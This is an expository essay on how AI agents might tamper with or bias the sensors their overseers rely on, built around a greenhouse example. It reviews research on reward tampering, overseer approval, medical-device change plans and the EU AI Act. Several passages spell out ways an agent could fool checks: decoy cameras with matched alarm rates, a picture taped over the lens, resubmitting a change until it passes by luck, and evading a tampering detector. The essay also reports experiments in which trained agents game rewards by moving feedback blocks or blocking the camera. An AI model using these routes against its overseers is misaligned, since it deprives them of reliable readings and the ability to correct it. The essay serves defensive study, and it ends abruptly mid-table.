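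In his main example, you are about to look at a wall and smell it. You are 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. You give a 0.5% chance each to white sandalwood under a red light and to ordinary red wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. You are certain that your eyes and nose won't both be fooled. If the wall is what it seems, you learn both facts, and your credence that it is red sandalwood rises to 1. If the light is red, you learn only that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume, so your credence rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The perfume case gives the same number, so your credence rises whatever happens.

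Good's theorem that free information can't hurt fails in this case. Suppose you must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. Before you enter the room, the bet is worth 0.99 to you, so you should take the payment. After looking and smelling, you are sure to prefer the bet. So by your present standards, you would do better to choose before you enter.

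The inquiry in this example is biased under Das's definition only because the two senses can't fail together. If they could, there would be a case in which you learned nothing and your credence stayed the same. The inquiry would still be biased under Salow's definition, because your credence would rise in every other case and never fall.

A software agent can avoid much of this trouble through the way it stores its readings. If its log records that the camera raised no alarm, the agent can check exactly what the log contains even if someone has covered the lens, so the averaging argument applies. If the parser instead writes "plant 7 is healthy" and the planner treats that as a fact, the agent is like someone who can't tell a red wall from a red light.

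Das raises two objections to the similar proposal that people's evidence consists only of how things appear to them. First, people can misjudge even their own sensations, as when someone who expects hot water briefly mistakes icy water for scalding water. Second, a newborn child would have no reason to trust appearances. The second objection is less serious in a greenhouse, because the designers can measure how often the camera is wrong before the agent relies on it.

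### A predictable shift that improves accuracy

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) gives a more ordinary reason to expect one's beliefs to drift. He argues that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning a rational person can't be sure how to respond to it. He imagines Haley, who has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. A fair coin determines whether it can. If she sees that the string can be completed as "planet", she knows she should be certain there is a word. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed an obvious one.

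In Dorst's model there is no word half the time, a word that she finds a quarter of the time, and a word that she misses a quarter of the time. Her rational credences in the three cases are 1/3, 1 and 2/3. When she misses a word, something about the letters still hints that there is one, although she can't be sure that she has picked up a hint. The average is

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.58

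Her credence starts at 0.50, so she can expect it to rise. She should still welcome the search, because it moves her credence towards the truth whether or not there is a word, though further when there is one.

Dorst also tested people. Half the participants saw a string that could be completed only if a coin had landed heads, and the other half saw one that could be completed only if it had landed tails. Average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. When participants instead saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but its meaning was clear, the groups diverged significantly less.

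A strict neutrality test would forbid Haley's search even though it makes her more accurate. The greenhouse agent might face the same choice with a tool that looks for early mould in pictures. A clear spot is easy to interpret, but a picture without one could mean either that there is no mould or that the agent missed it. Dorst also proves, however, that if people can always tell what their evidence supports, their beliefs won't shift predictably under any way of updating that they should trust for every decision. A predictable shift is still a good warning sign for a sensor with measured error rates.

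Forgetting makes the drift worse. Dorst proves that a long series of searches can make Haley almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads. Each search should make her more accurate about the coins, and she could have predicted this near certainty from the start. After each search, she forgets the letters but keeps her conclusion. An agent that stores its verdict on each picture and deletes the picture does much the same.

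### Neutral changes that still do harm

A sensor can change what a reader does without changing the reader's average belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge who knows how the investigation works. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60% of the time, even though her average belief across all results is still 0.3.

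The greenhouse agent could use the same method to save water. Suppose again that neglect costs 5 and a needless watering costs 1, so the overseer waters a plant only if the chance that it is dry exceeds one in six. The agent fits a camera that raises an alarm for 54% of dry plants and no healthy ones, and it truthfully reports these error rates. A plant that triggers no alarm now has a 16.5% chance of being dry, just under the overseer's limit. Out of a thousand plants, the overseer waters 162 and leaves 138 dry ones unwatered. The average cost per plant rises from 0.37 with the present camera to 0.69, which is hardly better than having no camera.

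The new camera is neutral for an informed reader, but the information test would rule it out, so the two tests complement each other.

A neutral change can also be useless to an uninformed overseer. An alarm that sounds at random for 31% of plants keeps the overseer's average credence at 0.30, because that average depends only on the alarm rate. The overseer gets no warning that the alarms have become meaningless.

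The result of the test can also depend on whose expectations it uses. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose the agent thinks that a plant is dry with probability 0.6, the overseer thinks 0.3, and both know the error rates. The agent expects the present camera to move the overseer to 0.44 on average, and the new lens to move them to 0.53. So an honest, well-announced upgrade is neutral by the overseer's expectations, but by the agent's it pushes the overseer towards the agent's opinion.

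The overseer's expectations are a better standard than the agent's, which could rule out an upgrade just because the agent expects it to reveal the truth. But the overseer's expectations leave a gap when the agent knows more than the overseer. For example, an agent that has found a plant to be dry expects the present camera to raise the overseer's credence that it is dry from 0.30 to 0.64. If the agent announces that it is covering the camera, the credence stays at 0.30 unless the overseer wonders why it wanted the camera covered. Disclosure should therefore include what the agent knew when it proposed the change.

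### Learning which goal to pursue

The most detailed version of the neutrality test concerns agents that learn their goals while they work, and so may influence their learning to end up with a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each possible reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It defines two properties that designers should want this process to have.

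A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected result. Each history has an average reward function, in which the possible reward functions are weighted by their probabilities. The expected result for a policy is the average of these over the histories the policy might lead to. In an unriggable process, this result is the same for every policy, at every stage.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only ever discovers facts about its environment. If μ stands for a possible environment, this means that

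P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum covers all possible environments. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines which goal is right.

The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer settles which career is the right goal. A career in banking gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and a career in medicine gives a reward of 1 if medicine is.

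If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the expected result is an even mixture whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks.

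Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both goals, the child in the riggable case still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under either goal taken separately. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, while for any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards would make the agent do so.

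An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward if its opponent wins instead. White's victory is the goal half the time with or without this swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

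They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same best behaviour, but the matching process may contain strange goals. For the child with independent parents, one matching process says that if both parents would answer "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The theorem lets designers describe the manipulation as honest learning about a different goal, but this doesn't change the behaviour, so the chess agent still loses on purpose.

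### What would have happened otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the answer on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. Suppose an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time. It can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what would have been written otherwise.

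The test of the remedy used Q-learning in a small grid. Money lies just north of the agent, a stethoscope just south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent accepts the first answer it hears as the right goal, and assigns equal probability to the goals if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so the right goal is whatever she would say. The table gives the value of each agent's best behaviour, with true rewards judged by the mother's answer.

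| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only the conversation changes its goal. In the second, it avoids both parents because it knows they would say "doctor", which would leave it with the less rewarding goal. It takes the money instead and counts it at half its value. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, which is a mistake whenever the parents disagree.

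The remedy requires a lot of work in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore decide beforehand what counts as "asking" and "a parent", and give up some of their ability to correct the process later.

Changing preferences make this harder, because there may be no fixed answer for the agent to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him, accepting one loss of 100 in return for a gain of 100 at every later step. A system that always uses his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever if he starts as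 a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

### From goals to sensors

Sensors are an easier case than preferences because whether a plant is dry or healthy doesn't depend on what anyone asks. The two properties carry over quite directly if we replace the question "which goal is right?" with "is this plant dry?"

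The uninformed overseer then has a riggable learning process, because the agent can move the expected answer by choosing a camera. The agent could also use a counterpart of the chess trick by secretly fitting a camera that never raises an alarm for a dry plant but does so for 44% of healthy ones. The alarm rate would still be 31%, so the overseer's average credence wouldn't move, but every alarm would be false. Out of a thousand plants, an overseer who waters those that trigger an alarm would water about 310 healthy ones and neglect all 300 dry ones.

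The informed overseer meets even the stronger standard, since their credence always reflects what the reading reveals about the plant. They still meet it when a picture covers the lens, because someone who learns nothing from the reading can't learn anything false from it. Neutrality therefore protects readers from being misled but not from losing information, and that loss might be enough for an agent that benefits when the camera reveals nothing.

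The counterfactual remedy is useful for readers that nobody can inform, such as an old valve controller. The agent can fit the new lens and add noise to the readings it sends the controller, so that they match what the old camera would probably have reported. The controller's average credence then stays at 0.30, while the overseer gets the better readings. This doesn't work for the higher threshold or the picture, which both failed the information test.

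All of this assumes the announced error rates are true. If the agent announces the new lens but tapes up the picture instead, an overseer who believes the announcement will take each silence to mean a 2% chance that a plant is dry. That is further from the truth than the 9% they would have believed if the agent had told them nothing.

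## Approval by an independent overseer

To apply the tests so far, someone must decide how bad it is to neglect a plant, set the intended range, list what the camera should reveal, and confirm that the announced error rates are true. If the agent does this itself, it is judging its own proposal. Under the fifth view, the agent may propose a change to its perception pipeline, but an overseer whose judgement the change cannot affect decides whether to allow it.

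Requiring approval is attractive for changes like the higher alarm threshold, which is an improvement only if wasted water matters more than neglected plants. No measurement can settle which should matter more to the greenhouse's owners, and they bear the loss if the agent chooses badly. Approval also works when nobody knows the agent's goals. Checking beforehand is safer because a bad change to the camera can remove the readings that would have exposed it.

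On this view, whether the agent may make a change is separate from whether the change is good. An overseer can approve a poor camera by mistake. An agent that fits the excellent new lens without asking still does something wrong, because everyone else will keep interpreting alarms by the old error rates. The information and neutrality tests remain useful evidence for the overseer.

### Approval that certifies itself

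Suppose the overseer of a greenhouse agent lets it change its camera first and then judges the change by the alarms that follow. If the overseer still assumes the camera's old error rates, the plants will look healthiest with a picture of healthy plants taped over the camera. An overseer who approves whatever makes the greenhouse look healthier will therefore approve the picture.

The agent can also fool a more suspicious overseer who rejects any camera that never raises an alarm. The new lens raises about 320 alarms per thousand plants. A camera that raises an alarm for 46% of healthy plants and no dry ones raises about as many, all of them false. If each plant's condition is independent of the others', the two cameras produce records with the same statistical pattern, so any rule based only on those records will approve both equally often. Checking whether the alarms fall after watering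 doesn't help, because an agent that controls the output can program that fall as well.

The overseer needs evidence about the plants that doesn't depend on what the agent does to the camera. A gardener can get it by pushing a finger into the soil. A health report that the agent writes from its own pictures doesn't count, even if it reaches the overseer through a separate channel.

### Checking a proposed change

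Before anyone relies on the new camera, the agent describes the change, predicts the camera's error rates and discloses what it knew when it made the proposal. The overseer then writes down what will count as passing the check, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the results.

Next, the overseer compares the camera with a reference that the agent doesn't control. They might test the soil by hand until they have found 100 dry plants and 100 healthy ones. To pass, the camera would have to raise at least 90 alarms for the dry plants and at most 10 for the healthy ones. The new lens would pass about 98% of the time, and the present camera about 0.3%. The picture would raise no alarms, so it would fail. The overseer shouldn't reveal which plants are in the test, or the agent could take the picture down just for those.

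The overseer can save work by running the old camera and the new lens side by side. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 334 of every 2,000 plants. The overseer can learn which is more accurate by inspecting only those plants, since the two are either both right or both wrong on the rest. The new lens will be right on 247 of them and the old camera on 87. But the old camera can't serve as the reference. Judged against it, the new lens would appear to make 334 mistakes and a perfect camera 260, while a camera that copied all its errors would appear to make none.

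For the higher threshold, the comparison shows the overseer exactly what would change. Both thresholds apply to the same pictures, so raising the threshold only removes alarms. The overseer can inspect the plants that would no longer trigger an alarm to see how many are dry.

The agent should keep the raw pictures in storage that it cannot edit. If someone doubts the new software months later, they can run the old software on the same pictures. Stored pictures can't show what another lens would have captured, so the old camera should stay in place for a while after a physical change.

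The overseer should also be able to reverse the change. For example, approval could expire unless the overseer renews it, returning the greenhouse to the old camera. Otherwise, someone has to notice a fault before the greenhouse switches back, perhaps while relying on the faulty camera. Nobody can restore deleted pictures or dead plants, so the agent should delete nothing during a trial and start with a single row.

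The overseer should compare each proposed change with the last version they fully tested, as well as with the version now in use. Otherwise, if each change is allowed to lower the detection rate by two percentage points, ten approved changes could reduce it from 80% to 60%.

### Calibrating and adjusting

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard reference published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, distinguishes calibration from adjustment, which people outside the field often confuse. To calibrate an instrument, someone first establishes how its readings relate to known values from measurement standards, including the uncertainty in both, and then uses that relation to work out results from later readings. Unlike calibration, adjustment changes the instrument itself so that it gives prescribed readings for given values, and the instrument usually needs recalibrating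 afterwards.

In the greenhouse, the counterpart of calibration is testing the camera on plants of known condition to find how often it raises an alarm for dry plants and for healthy ones. Raising the threshold is an adjustment that makes those rates out of date, so someone has to measure them again and tell every reader.

An agent can't do all of this by itself. *Understanding the Limits of Self-Calibration Under ISO/VIM Traceability*, by the calibration company SIMCO, describes instruments that measure their own internal reference and correct themselves until the readings look right. People call this self-calibration, but it is usually adjustment, and it doesn't link the readings to anything outside the instrument. A greenhouse agent that tuned its threshold to match its own estimate of how many plants were dry would be doing much the same.

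The required link is called traceability. JCGM (2023), in a draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition, defines it as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a reference, each contributing to the uncertainty. The overseer might check the camera against a soil probe, and check the probe by weighing soil samples before and after drying them.

Uncertainty in the overseer's measurements can change its decision. Suppose the overseer sorts the plants with a probe that mislabels 5% of dry plants and 5% of healthy ones. About 11% of the plants it labels dry will actually be healthy, so the new lens will seem to detect only 85% of dry plants when it really detects 95%. An overseer who ignored the probe's errors would usually reject the lens. JCGM also warns that traceability doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake.

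Calibration is a prerequisite for adjustment in the third edition, but only sometimes in the 2023 draft. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed in January 2026 to put a later draft to a vote of its member organisations.

### Neither blocking nor engineering changes

These checks work only if the agent lets people carry them out and act on the results. Corrigibility is the property of not resisting correction. A corrigible agent should not block sensor changes that its overseer wants, or engineer changes that it wants itself.

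If the overseer decides to fit a worse camera, the agent may warn them that it will miss more dry plants, but should then let them fit the camera. It shouldn't hide the replacement or make the old camera impossible to remove.

Attempts by the agent to engineer approval for a change can be harder to spot. The agent might let dust gather on the old lens before it is compared with a new one, or keep proposing the same change until it passes by luck. A camera no better than the current one has only a 0.3% chance of passing the test of 200 plants, but if the agent can submit it 200 times, it has almost an even chance of passing at least once. The overseer should therefore count failed attempts and demand stronger evidence each time.

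This combination is hard to build because, as Everitt and colleagues found, an agent that plans for changes to its model may resist an upgrade, while one that ignores such changes has no reason to report a dirty lens. Designers could reward the agent for every proposal the overseer approves, but that would give it a reason to manipulate the overseer, a problem that also affects training methods based on approval.

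They could instead reward accurate forecasts of a camera's error rates. If the agent forecasts an alarm with probability p and the true rate is q, its average squared error is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The agent does best by forecasting honestly, since that makes the first part zero. But the second part depends on the camera. For dry plants it is 0.16 with the present camera, 0.0475 with the new lens and 0 with the picture. An agent that minimizes its error would therefore choose the picture, just as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent chooses its delusion box. To avoid this, the overseer should choose which cameras the agent makes forecasts about, and the agent's score shouldn't depend on which one the overseer installs.

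### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators already use approval in advance for software that interprets readings from medical instruments. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, the agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. A plan has three components:

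- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the criteria it must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the testing will keep the device safe and effective.

Slides from an FDA webinar, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), add practical details similar to the greenhouse check. According to the slides, the protocol should cover how the manufacturer determines the reference standard and keeps test data separate. The manufacturer should compare the unmodified device with versions that each contain a single change, and consider the combined effect of all the changes.

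Changes to a device's inputs can qualify. FDA's examples are accepting the same type of signal from a different make of imaging system and adding a limited new input such as the patient's age. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer must be able to test them.

The FDA says it will also consider plans for automatic updates, which software makes without human action. It notes that these are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. The plan must state which changes are automatic.

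Paulsen and colleagues use an imaging system that highlights possible cancers to show which changes need a new application. The system's plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, which becomes 20% faster and performs as well as before, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application. It does need one to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't mention that.

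The manufacturer can't widen its own permission, because changing the plan generally requires a new application. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the law prohibits its sale. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier one. To guard against gradual drift, a comparison with an earlier device that had a change plan must use the version from before any changes under that plan, unless FDA has since cleared the changed version.

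FDA's arrangement is less independent than proponents of the fifth view would like, because the manufacturer runs the tests and FDA reviews the method in advance. Few manufacturers have used it so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

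The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk AI systems, such as those that can significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. It defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

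A distributor or a business using a high-risk system may also take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies the system, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg gives the postponed compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

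Both sets of rules apply to manufacturers and other companies, not to the software, so the company is responsible if a device rewrites its own parser. To comply, the company must build the device so that it makes only approved changes, but the rules don't specify how to do this technically.

### Overseers who are slow or unsure

An overseer can often judge an agent's proposed change by testing it, even if they don't understand it. For example, someone can test a camera against soil samples without knowing how its software works. But the test covers only the conditions they try, so a camera that works in daylight might still fail at dusk, and people may have trouble recognising tampering at all. The overseer can reasonably refuse any change they can't test and leave the agent to propose one they can, although this means they will sometimes reject a good upgrade.

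Approval also takes time. Suppose the agent checks each plant once a day, and neglect again counts as a loss of 5 and a needless watering as a loss of 1. Each day without the new lens then adds a loss of 0.26 per plant. An undetected picture adds a loss of 1.13 per plant per day compared with the present camera, because the overseer sees no alarms and waters nothing. If reviewing a proposal takes two days and an unreviewed picture would stay up for thirty, skipping the review is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1.5% of proposals are pictures. The overseer can review less when delay does more harm or mistakes are discovered sooner.

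Sometimes the agent can't wait for approval, as when a leaf falls over the lens at night. The overseer can give standing permission for repairs that restore the last approved state, such as removing the leaf or switching to an approved spare. The agent should record the repair and photograph a test card so that the overseer can compare the result with earlier pictures. If the repair needs something the overseer hasn't approved, the agent can water every plant without using the camera. This costs 0.70 per plant, compared with 0.37 when the camera works, which is acceptable for one night. The overseer should still investigate frequent emergencies, because an agent could bypass approval by causing them.

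No list of permitted changes can be complete. The FDA requires another review of significant changes outside the approved plan, and an overseer can do the same. The overseer can also base permissions on who uses the affected readings, which covers many changes nobody anticipated individually.

| Who uses the reading | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's planner | A second camera for planning | Make the change, record it and keep the raw data |
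| The reward function | A new threshold for alarms that affect reward | Propose it for a side-by-side trial |
| The overseer | A new parser for the overseer's log | Propose it for a test against a reference, while the old log keeps running |
| Whoever checks the agent | The reference probe or the record of changes | Report faults, but change nothing |

If a camera's output has several uses, the strictest rule among those uses applies. The overseer also has to trace indirect uses. For example, if the agent writes reports from its planner's estimates, a faulty planning camera will mislead the overseer too.

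Even an accurate camera that only the planner uses is risky, because it gives the agent information that the overseer lacks. Emmons and colleagues showed that such private knowledge can give even a helpful assistant a reason to hide things. The overseer can ask for a copy of the new readings, but once the overseer relies on that copy, the camera should fall under the stricter rule for readings that the overseer uses.

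## Whether agents trained by reward manipulate their sensors

Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-maximising agent with access to a delusion box has good reason to use it. Training might still produce an agent that never does, because it never finds the box or develops useful habits first. Experiments can test two of the views. If good goals are enough, an agent that has learned to value the right thing should leave its sensors alone even when it could alter them. If causal incentives matter most, changing how feedback reaches an agent should change how often it tampers.

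### Two early cases

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents without writing a reward function by hand. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A program inferred the reward function that best explained the choices, and the agent learned to collect that reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the evaluator less than an hour.

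The method failed with a simulated robot meant to grasp an object. The robot put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the picture, so they rewarded this behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

The robot didn't alter the camera, but it made the image a less reliable guide to what it was supposed to show, as a photograph held in front of the lens would. This didn't require a plan to deceive anyone, since training reinforced whatever the evaluators preferred. The researchers gave the evaluators a better view and left the robot's goal unchanged.

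In the same year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tomato garden on a small grid. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its square, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One square holds a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered, so staying there brings the highest possible reward. But a plant that was wet when the agent put on the bucket has only about a 5% chance of still being wet 100 steps later, the length of a full episode.

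A performance function, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of their grid worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the performance function in worlds where the two differ. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm can detect that its reward is misleading.

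They also ask how an agent could know that the bucket changes only its observations. The square might instead contain the switch for a sprinkler that waters the whole garden, which would be an excellent discovery. In either case, the agent steps on the square, all the plants look wet, and it gets the same reward. One remedy they discuss is to let the agent learn the reward of a situation while it is in a different one, so that it can check readings from inside the bucket against readings from outside it.

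### Feedback in movable blocks

In most simulations, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers the agent's reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection. Its three-dimensional world stores feedback in ordinary objects, usually a pair of blocks, and the agent receives the difference between the blocks' positions along one axis as its feedback value.

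A program sends a reward of 3 by placing the second block three units from the first block's original position. The agent can change the reading by pushing either block. Moving the second block causes an error only until the program places it again, but moving the first makes every later reading wrong, because the program keeps measuring from that block's original position. The blocks can represent anything that carries feedback, including a person whose opinions the agent might influence.

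*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares training methods in this world. The agent collects small apples, worth 1 each, in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value in the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value the program had written.

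This measure includes accidents, such as an agent bumping into a block on its way to an apple. To see how common accidents were, the researchers trained one agent on the true rewards through a secure channel. It disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and scored 14.8 on average. An ordinary agent that read its reward from the blocks disturbed them in 78% of episodes and scored 1.0. Kumar and colleagues describe such an agent going straight to the blocks and carrying them around, ignoring the apples.

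The agent with the secure channel behaved as the view about good goals predicts. It had learned to value apples, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. But it learned this from a reward it couldn't tamper with, and a greenhouse has no secure channel for providing one.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

In ordinary training, an agent acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. If an action corrupts its own score, training reinforces the corruption. Decoupled approval, the method Uesato and colleagues propose, breaks this connection in four steps:

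1. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The overseer rates the other, called the query, by how good it would have been in the same situation.
4. Training changes how likely the agent is to choose the query, according to that rating.

Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's true rating of query k in state s, and let c(s′) be the error caused by tampering, which depends on the state s′ that the agent's action led to. The agent receives

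δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The error depends on the action the agent took, not on the query. Suppose a greenhouse agent is equally likely to water a plant or tamper with the display that shows its ratings. The overseer rates watering 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next rating the display shows.

| Training | Average rating for watering | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
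| Decoupled | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

With decoupling, half the ratings arrive just after the agent has tampered, whichever action is being rated. The average ratings for both actions therefore rise by 5, and watering still has the higher average, so training still reinforces it. The effect is similar to having the overseer rate every action before the agent takes it, except that the agent doesn't have to wait.

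Uesato and colleagues apply the method to two kinds of learning. For policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, they prove that the average adjustment is the same as it would be without tampering. For Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, they prove that the differences between estimates approach the differences between the overseer's true ratings, provided that training corrects for how often each action is rated. Without that correction, even decoupled training can end with an agent that tampers.

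Both proofs assume that tampering raises every rating equally. Suppose instead that the display adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 1 for watering and 10 × p for tampering. Tampering is then rated higher than watering if p is 0.5, but lower if p is below 0.1, in which case training makes it even rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that, for a similar reason, the method often works even when their assumption fails, but they haven't proved it.

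The table shows how the methods did with the apples. Each approval agent tries only to get a good rating for its current step. The ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, with no attempt to penalise tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
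| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Approval alone greatly reduced tampering, because a short-sighted agent has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block. Approval agents without decoupling mostly gathered apples but picked up a block when they came across one. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, so its remaining tampering may have been accidental.

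These results suggest that an independent overseer is not enough if the agent can alter the overseer's ratings. The overseer's judgement was equally good in all four approval experiments, but the agent could alter the rating on its way back. An overseer who checks the plants by hand has the same problem if the agent controls the file that stores the verdict.

The experimental conditions also favored the method, because training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Decoupled ratings are harder to give, because the overseer has to imagine the result of an action the agent did not take.

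### Training against a tampering detector

Designers might prefer to keep ordinary training and punish tampering when they detect it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. The agent lost reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability went above 0.5. The researchers first tested the detector on an ordinary agent that had played no part in the detector's training, and it caught every episode in which that agent tampered.

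The agent that trained against the detector still tampered in 84% of episodes, so the penalty failed to stop the tampering. The increase from 78% means little, since results for ordinary agents varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs. But under the penalty, the agent learned a method that the detector often missed. It turned back and forth between the two blocks and moved each one slightly, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering an early end.

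The same penalty reduced tampering by the agent with secure rewards from 6% to 2%. It could therefore make an agent more careful to avoid tampering when tampering brought it no benefit. With ordinary training, the agent could still gain reward from any tampering the detector missed. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with a method such as decoupled approval, so that the agent gains nothing from undetected tampering.

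### Blocking a camera to score twice

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, their method of short-sighted training with an overseer's approval, in an environment called Camera Dropbox. It is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want one box in the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in.

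If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode doesn't end after one delivery, and the agent can deliver both boxes. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that plans ahead should always block the camera if it has time to finish.

To set the overseer's approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy under the intended reward, which counts a second box as a loss, and used the value that this policy assigns to each situation. Moving a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward and doesn't help with the intended task, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to do it.

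The table gives the rates from the 2026 reproduction by Heath, including the best run with learned approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
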